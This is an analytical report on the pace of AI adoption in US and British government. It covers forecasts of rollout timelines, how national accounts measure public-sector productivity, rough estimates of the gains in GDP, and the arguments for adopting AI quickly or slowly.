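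AI agents could shorten several stages at once, because they can write and test the software that connects an old database to a new system. If agents halved the trial, evaluation and rollout, the 50 months would fall to 37. If they cut those three stages to nothing, 24 months would remain, because agents don't change how often Congress approves funding. In the column for existing budgets, cutting the same stages to nothing would reduce the lag from 26 months to almost zero. How much agents speed up adoption therefore depends heavily on which budget pays for them.

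The agents cannot yet replace staff in demanding work without supervision. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from 17 November 2026 in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI does research, and many government tasks are more routine, so an agent that failed this test could still sort applications well. The agency would have to run its own test to find out, and would probably keep paying for human checks in the meantime.

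Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for rethinking slow forecasts, including two that concern agents: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would shorten the rollout estimate first. The AI Futures Project goes further and expects superintelligent AI to help its developers persuade governments to cut red tape. In this model, that would count as a central rule change, so its probability belongs in the chance of an order.

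### A forecast for each level

Access to AI in the US federal government is already close to its maximum, so the forecast depends mostly on whether that access is renewed. Discounts on ChatGPT and Claude run until about the start of 2029, so a 90% chance that most federal employees still have an official AI assistant at the end of 2027 seems reasonable. The remaining 10% covers a budget crisis or another ban.

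A logistic curve can extend the Gallup series on the share of public employees who use AI at work, which rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 43% at the end of 2025. On this curve, the log odds of the share p, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by a constant k each year. They rose from −1.59 to −0.28 in two and a half years, so k is about 0.52. Two more years at that rate would bring them to 0.76, which is a share of 68%. If only 80% of public employees have jobs in which AI is useful, the same method gives 63%. About two-thirds by the end of 2027 is a fair central estimate, though growth slowed a little after mid-2024, which is a reason to lean towards the lower figure.

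Embedded adoption is much harder to forecast, and for a new system that becomes available in December 2026 the model gives these dates:

| Share of agencies that have finished installing it | Existing budget | New money from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | February 2029 | February 2031 |
| 51% | February 2030 | February 2032 |
| 66% | February 2031 | February 2033 |

These dates use p = 0.3, about the rate at which hospitals adopted records while the government was paying them to. They cover only agencies that apply every year, and many never will. The hospitals' earlier rate was 4%, mainly because much of the benefit went to others. At that rate, only 12% of agencies would have finished by the last row. The table therefore applies to systems that mainly benefit the agency that buys them. Agencies could take decades to adopt a system that mostly benefits other agencies or the public, unless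 they are subsidized or ordered to do so.

### Forecasts that events can score

Sarma and colleagues complain that few of the field's forecasts have come due, and forecasts of public-sector adoption are even scarcer. They describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap suggests that researchers expect deployment to be very slow, but their answers shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is worded, and nobody will be able to check them soon. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035, but they say that 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", which is too vague to check.

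In the small sample of forecasts that can now be checked, people underestimated how fast institutions buy AI and overestimated how fast they rebuild around software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the AI Futures Project's scenario, published predictions in 2021 for the years up to 2026. According to AI as Normal Technology, these were strikingly accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. The later scenario had the Pentagon signing large contracts with AI companies in late 2026, but it signed $800 million of them in mid-2025. American firms also underestimated their own use of AI, by 2.3 percentage points over six months. Governments, however, have overestimated how fast they can replace large systems, as the VA did in its schedule.

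The next readings are due soon:

| Date | What to check | Latest figure | Reading that would bring the forecast forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Technology Modernization Fund's authority to make awards | Expires that day | Congress renews it for a year or more |
| February to March 2027 | Renewals of Gemini, Grok and Perplexity | Less than $1 per agency | Most agencies keep paying at the normal price |
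| During 2027 | Federal inventory of AI uses for 2026 | 3,600 uses, about 40% of them deployed | More than 6,000 uses, with over half deployed |
| End of 2027 | VA hospitals with the new records system | 19 | 45, as the VA plans |
| End of 2027 | Public employees who use AI at work (Gallup) | 43% at the end of 2025 | Above 70% |
| 2028–29 | British departments' net saving from AI and automation | No result yet | 1.5% or more |

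The inventory is the most useful of these for embedded adoption. If it grows by 69% again, as it did in 2025, it will list about 6,100 uses for 2026, but the total could rise just because agencies report more small experiments. The share deployed is harder to inflate. If it stays at around 40% while the total rises, agencies are starting projects faster than they finish them, and the forecast's rollout stage needs to be longer than 12 months.

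To reach 45 hospitals, the VA must keep up its 2026 pace throughout 2027. Given its record and the calls for a pause, a 40% chance seems about right. Forecasters can score these predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 40% forecast would score 0.36 if the VA reaches 45 hospitals and 0.16 if it doesn't.

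## When economic effects and effects on governing would appear

An agency that finishes installing an AI system in 2029 may decide claims faster within months, but the improvement may never appear in national statistics. Economists usually judge a technology by how much it adds to output, and government output is hard to measure because most of it has no price. Statisticians must find another way to value a court judgment or a benefits decision, and the United States and the United Kingdom use different methods.

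### Output that equals its cost

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US national accounts, including gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. It values most government services at what they cost to provide, mainly staff pay, supplies, and wear on buildings and equipment. According to BEA's *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment* (2019), the government's output equals its costs by definition, and estimates of real output generally assume that productivity never changes.

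Suppose the 1,000 caseworkers at the hypothetical benefits agency use AI to decide 10% more claims in the same hours. The agency's costs don't change, so neither does its recorded output. If it instead decides the same number of claims and leaves 100 posts empty, it saves about $8.6 million a year at $50 an hour, and its recorded output falls by that amount. GDP stays lower until the people who would have filled those posts produce something elsewhere. A cashable saving, which return rules favour, would therefore first appear in GDP as a small loss. An AI subscription adds its price to recorded government output even if nobody uses it.

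BEA accepts that counting services directly, such as fires extinguished or patients treated, would be better where possible. Its research on such measures was still preliminary in 2019. The Postal Service and other public bodies that sell their services are an exception, because BEA counts them as businesses and values their output at market prices.

### Counting activities in Britain

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts activities where it can and weights each one by its cost, as ONS explains in its guide to sources and methods:

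output this year ÷ output last year = Σ wᵢ × (Qᵢ this year ÷ Qᵢ last year)

Here Qᵢ is the number of times staff carried out activity i, and wᵢ is that activity's share of last year's costs. Suppose an office spends 60% of its budget on first decisions and 40% on appeals. With AI, it makes 5% more decisions, and because those decisions are better, it hears 10% fewer appeals. The formula gives 0.6 × 1.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.99, so recorded output falls by 1% even though the office has improved.

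ONS corrects some of these errors by adjusting for quality, using measures such as survival after surgery, delays in court, and fraud and error in benefits. But even the adjusted figures can miss improvements from AI. For tax administration, ONS mostly counts taxpayers, and their number doesn't rise when HMRC answers letters faster. Copilot licences would improve HMRC's figures only if HMRC used fewer staff or other inputs, or narrowed the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay.

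ONS counted 61.9% of public service output directly in 2023, according to its accredited figures from March 2026. For the rest, including defence and immigration, it assumes that output equals inputs, as BEA does. Recorded immigration output rose 20.6% in 2023, mainly because the government supported more asylum seekers, often in unusually expensive accommodation. If AI had helped officials clear asylum claims sooner and fewer people had needed housing, recorded output would have grown more slowly.

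### Britain's record since 1997

Public service productivity is the volume of services divided by the volume of everything used to provide them, including staff and software. The table combines the ONS's accredited figures and its provisional figures of November 2026 with averages from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS).

| Period | Change per year |
|---|---|
| 1997 to 2009 | −0.2% |
| 2009 to 2019 | +0.7% |
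| 2020 | −14% |
| 2022 | +3.8% |
| 2023 | +1.4% |
| 2024 (provisional) | +0.7% |
| 2025 (provisional) | +0.5% |
| Year to June 2026 (provisional) | +0.3% |

Public service productivity grew by an average of 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, compared with 1.1% for the whole economy, according to the Institute for Government's *Public service productivity*. Esnaashari and colleagues point out that those were two decades of digital transformation programmes. The faster growth after 2009 may partly reflect cuts to investment, which reduce inputs immediately but harm services later.

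The gap with the rest of the economy still looks wide, although ONS warns against comparing public service productivity directly with output per hour. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, reports that output per hour across the economy grew by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour counts only labour as an input, so a firm can raise it by buying more machines, whereas the public service measure counts the machines as inputs too.

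Growth in public services has slowed as Copilot has spread, which is weak evidence against a large early effect. But the estimates are rough, and ONS gives a 95% range of −1.9% to 2.9% for 2025, based on how much its quarterly and annual methods have differed in the past.

A recovery would also be hard to credit to AI. The IFS estimates that the government's plans require public service productivity to rise by 2.9% by 2028–29. Productivity in 2025 was 2.9% below its 2019 level, so public services could achieve that rise by returning to their pre-pandemic level.

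### How much office assistants could add

A rough estimate of the gain in GDP multiplies four numbers:

gain = public share of GDP × share of work affected × time saved × realisation share

The IFS estimates that the government directly produced 12% of UK GDP in 2023. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that AI saves 19 minutes a day, which is 4.2% of a 7.5-hour day. Nobody has measured the share of public work that AI affects or the share of saved time that turns into output, so the first row of the table uses assumed values of one half and one quarter.

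| Case | Public share | Work affected | Time saved | Realisation share | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 12% | 50% | 4.2% | 25% | 0.06% |
| All saved time becomes output | 12% | 50% | 4.2% | 100% | 0.25% |
| Government, education and health industries | 19% | 50% | 4.2% | 25% | 0.10% |
| Departments' central administration only | 12% | 2% | 4.2% | 25% | 0.003% |
| Agents take over a tenth of the work | 12% | 10% | 50% | 75% | 0.45% |
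| Agents take over half of the work | 12% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 2.25% |

In an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, the first row is worth about £1.9 billion a year. The gain happens once and then persists, and an economy growing by 1.5% a year would add as much in about two weeks. The gain equals a 0.5% rise in public output, which is far too small to detect within ONS's range for a single year. The fourth row uses administration's share of departmental spending, since most public employees are nurses, teachers and others who do much of their work away from a screen.

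The figures for agents are larger because an agent that handles a whole procedure saves more time, and managers can use a freed post more easily than scattered minutes. But these gains need embedded adoption, which takes years. If agencies followed the last section's faster timetable, with 30% finished by early 2029 and 66% by early 2031, the 0.45% would be about 0.14% in 2029 and 0.30% in 2031.

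The US government's share of GDP is also about 12%, so a similar calculation applies. US statistics would record almost none of the direct gain.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising an office takes staff away from their ordinary work, so productivity can fall before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart. New procedures and trained staff are a kind of investment, but statisticians mostly don't count creating them as output. Recorded productivity is therefore too low at first. It is too high later because the office benefits from an asset that statisticians don't count as an input.

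Suppose 100 staff decide 10,000 claims a year. In the first year, ten of them redesign the work around AI instead of deciding claims. In the second year, five are still redesigning it, while the other 95 work 10% faster. From the third year, all 100 decide claims and work 20% faster.

| Year | Claims decided | Change from before | Running total of claims gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | −10% | −1,000 |
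| 2 | 10,450 | +4.5% | −550 |
| 3 | 12,000 | +20% | +1,450 |

An evaluator who stopped after one year, or added up the first two, would report a loss. A return test that allows too little time can therefore reject the reorganisations with the highest returns. A tool that nobody reorganises around, such as Copilot, passes easily because it causes no early dip.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse any disappointing figure. In 2023 productivity in Britain's courts, prisons, probation and fire services fell by 9.1%, mostly because of longer court delays, more reoffending and less safe prisons. Without the adjustment for quality, it fell by only about 2%. ONS links part of the rise in these services' inputs to spending on digital platforms, so the fall could be mistaken for the start of a J-curve, but most of it is unlikely to be a temporary effect of that investment.

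A forecaster who expects a J-curve should be able to identify the investment behind it, such as hours spent on training and redesign. Few British departments have done much training or redesign for AI, so the J-curve is a weak explanation for the lack of gains so far.

Publication adds another delay. The ONS published its accredited figures for 2023 in March 2026, and its provisional figures don't reflect later changes in quality. If a British office finished installing a system in early 2029 and reached its full gain in 2031, that gain would appear in the accredited statistics in about spring 2034.

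### Budgets and official forecasts

Productivity gains in the public sector also improve the government's finances less than private sector gains do. When a firm becomes more productive, its profits or wages rise and the government taxes them. The IFS points out that public services have no profits to tax and no direct link between productivity and pay. The Treasury benefits mainly by avoiding later spending increases. If departments achieved only half of their planned productivity gains, keeping services at the planned level would cost an extra £9 billion in 2028–29. A return test would struggle to count this kind of saving, because it is money that departments never request.

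Over decades, the rate of productivity growth makes a very large difference to health spending. The IFS reports that in 2024 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, projected that health spending would reach 10.7% of GDP in 2073–74 if health productivity grew quickly and 20.1% if it grew slowly.

Short-term forecasts are unlikely to show the effects of AI in government. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) covers productivity together with potential output and labour supply, for the economy as a whole. A gain of 0.06% of GDP spread over several years would usually disappear when the forecaster rounded each year's growth to one decimal place. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office forecasts GDP as BEA measures it, so its economists would have no reason to raise their forecast of government output even if they were certain that AI would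 double the speed of federal claims processing. AI can affect the GDP forecast through private firms, where a separate lag applies.

Changes in measurement can easily affect productivity statistics more than AI office assistants do. Taylor reports that when ONS adopted a better count of working hours in September 2026, its estimate of growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 rose from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. The difference adds up to about 6% over the decade, roughly a hundred times the gain in the table's first row. A recent British review of public service statistics suggested that better methods would have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to measured GDP growth since 1997.

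### Decisions that other people wait for

Government may affect the economy more through the people who wait for its decisions, such as a developer who needs a planning permit or a nurse who needs a licence. If AI speeds up these decisions, the extra output appears in private firms, so even the American accounts would record it.

Suppose firms seek permits each year for £100 billion of projects, which earn 8% a year once they are running. If AI got every permit issued six months sooner, an extra £50 billion of projects would be running at any time. They would produce £4 billion a year, or 0.13% of a £3 trillion economy, about twice the gain from office assistants.

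That assumes the agency's own work causes the wait. If a permit takes 24 months but officials spend only four of them reading and drafting, and the rest goes on surveys and public consultation, halving the officials' part saves two months and the gain falls to about £1.3 billion. Forecasters need to know which step is slowest, and a measure of minutes saved per employee doesn't show this.

When a queue is growing, though, a small gain can matter a lot. Suppose a court receives 10,000 cases a year and finishes 9,800, so its backlog grows by 200. Finishing 2% more cases would almost stop that growth. Saving 19 minutes a day would be enough if about half of that time went into finishing more cases. If only a quarter did, the backlog would still grow by about 100 a year.

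Britain's Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, is an obvious candidate. The IFS reports that its productivity in processing cases fell sharply after 2019 and has only partly recovered. But if the court is short of judges, barristers or courtrooms, saving clerks' time would do little to speed up cases.

Faster benefit decisions mostly get money to claimants sooner, which adds little to GDP even when it matters a great deal to them. Many other things also affect an office's speed. ONS figures show that productivity in administering benefits rose by 10.6% in 2023, partly because the department kept fewer temporary staff while moving people onto Universal Credit. That rise is about 20 times the 0.5% gain from office assistants, and ONS does not attribute any of it to AI.

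### Why slow adoption could weaken the state

The effects on governing don't depend on whether GDP rises. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest argument for hurrying government adoption of AI. Vaintrob expects the US government to fall further behind private companies. It will still have scarce technical staff, old systems, slow purchasing and a lack of reward for taking risks, while companies that use AI well will earn money and gain experience that help them use the next version.

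Vaintrob gives three reasons why this matters. First, officials may have to respond to dangerous AI systems or sudden economic changes faster than they can without AI. Second, elected governments may lose the ability to oversee companies that use AI to lobby or that supply the government's own tools. Third, pressure to automate will keep building, so an agency that waits may have to adopt AI during a crisis, with less time for testing and more powerful systems to control.

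The effect of the government's lag in AI depends partly on how the gap is measured. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and the government is always two years behind. When companies have systems of strength 4, the government has systems of strength 1. Two years later, companies have 16 and the government has 4. The difference has grown from 3 to 12, but the ratio is still four to one. If overseeing a company depends on the ratio, a constant lag leaves the government no worse off. But if a task such as finding a flaw in a rival's system before anyone uses it requires an absolute level of skill, the government may reach that level too late.

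Some of Vaintrob's evidence from early 2025 is out of date. Surveys at the time showed public employees using AI less than other Americans, but by the end of that year Gallup found that public and private employees used it at similar rates. The gap in contracts and finished systems has lasted longer. Vaintrob also warned that power could shift within government towards bodies that adopt AI first, and the Defense Department now holds almost all of the potential value of federal AI contracts.

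Adoption has also jumped suddenly, with the Treasury's payment checks and GenAI.mil. These cases support the prediction that slow adoption can end abruptly, but they involved access to tools that others had already built and tested, which is much safer than rebuilding procedures in a hurry.

### The case for going slowly

The opposing argument is that people cannot switch governments the way they can switch companies. A wrong decision about a pension or a visa has legal force, so officials must be able to explain it and the person affected must be able to challenge it. Automation can also repeat a mistake many times before a court rules. If a system decides a million cases a year and gets 1% wrong in the same unlawful way, it makes 10,000 unlawful decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years before the government conceded in court that its method was unlawful.

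Vaintrob accepts that government adoption of AI carries risks. Whoever controls the government's AI systems could use them to influence decisions or access sensitive data, and agencies that rely on a few suppliers may regulate those suppliers less firmly. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict, and other countries could respond to American adoption by rushing their own. Even steady adoption could make officials too comfortable with the risks.

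These are good reasons to test systems and check their legal basis, but they don't justify a return-on-investment rule. The promise of large savings helped Robodebt win approval, and lawyers were the ones who saw the problem. If agencies judge software only by whether it pays for itself, they can approve an unlawful system or delay one that is lawful and useful.

Delaying an official AI system also protects accountability less than it seems to if staff use AI anyway. Esnaashari and colleagues note that workers who choose their own tools also have to judge the risks alone. During a two-year delay, chatbots that the agency cannot inspect may influence its letters and reports.

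I think the two sides disagree less about speed than about which checks to keep. Vaintrob argues that no single lever controls adoption across the government, and recommends measures that help with both speed and safety, such as reusing security approvals and building up the government's own testing staff. Burdensome safeguards can backfire because agencies drop them in a crisis. The two sides still disagree most about how likely such a crisis is. Someone who thinks it unlikely can accept a slow, careful rollout, while someone who expects one within a few years has to count delay as a risk.

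### Small teams and whole institutions

Much of what Vaintrob worries about does not require every office to change. A few dozen specialists can test a new AI model, and their findings are useful to the whole government. Using AI to process claims, however, requires each office to change its own procedures. The dates below for embedded adoption come from the last section's model and range from the earliest date under an existing budget to the latest date when new money is needed.

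| Effect | What it requires | When it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new AI models | Specialists and computing power | Within months |
| Advising leaders in an emergency | A small team with good tools | Within months |
| Screening payments across government | One central system and an order to use it | Already in use |
| Faster benefits, permits and court cases | Embedded adoption in each office | 2029 to 2033 |
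| Enforcing rules on thousands of companies | Embedded adoption among inspectors, and staff to act on the results | 2029 to 2033 |

Return-on-investment rules are a small obstacle for the specialist teams. If 30 people each use $150 of AI a month, the bill is $54,000 a year, which an agency can usually find without a new budget request. Such a team would probably fail a strict savings test, because the accounts don't record prevented disasters as savings, but its AI bill is too small to trigger one. Hiring is harder, because the government competes with AI companies for the same people. Vaintrob suggests recruiting experts outside government in advance, so that agencies can borrow them at short notice.

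A small team can find a problem much faster than the government can act on it. If specialists discover that hundreds of companies are using an unsafe system, inspectors still have to visit those companies, lawyers have to bring cases, and courts have to hear them, and all of those offices are on the slower timetable.
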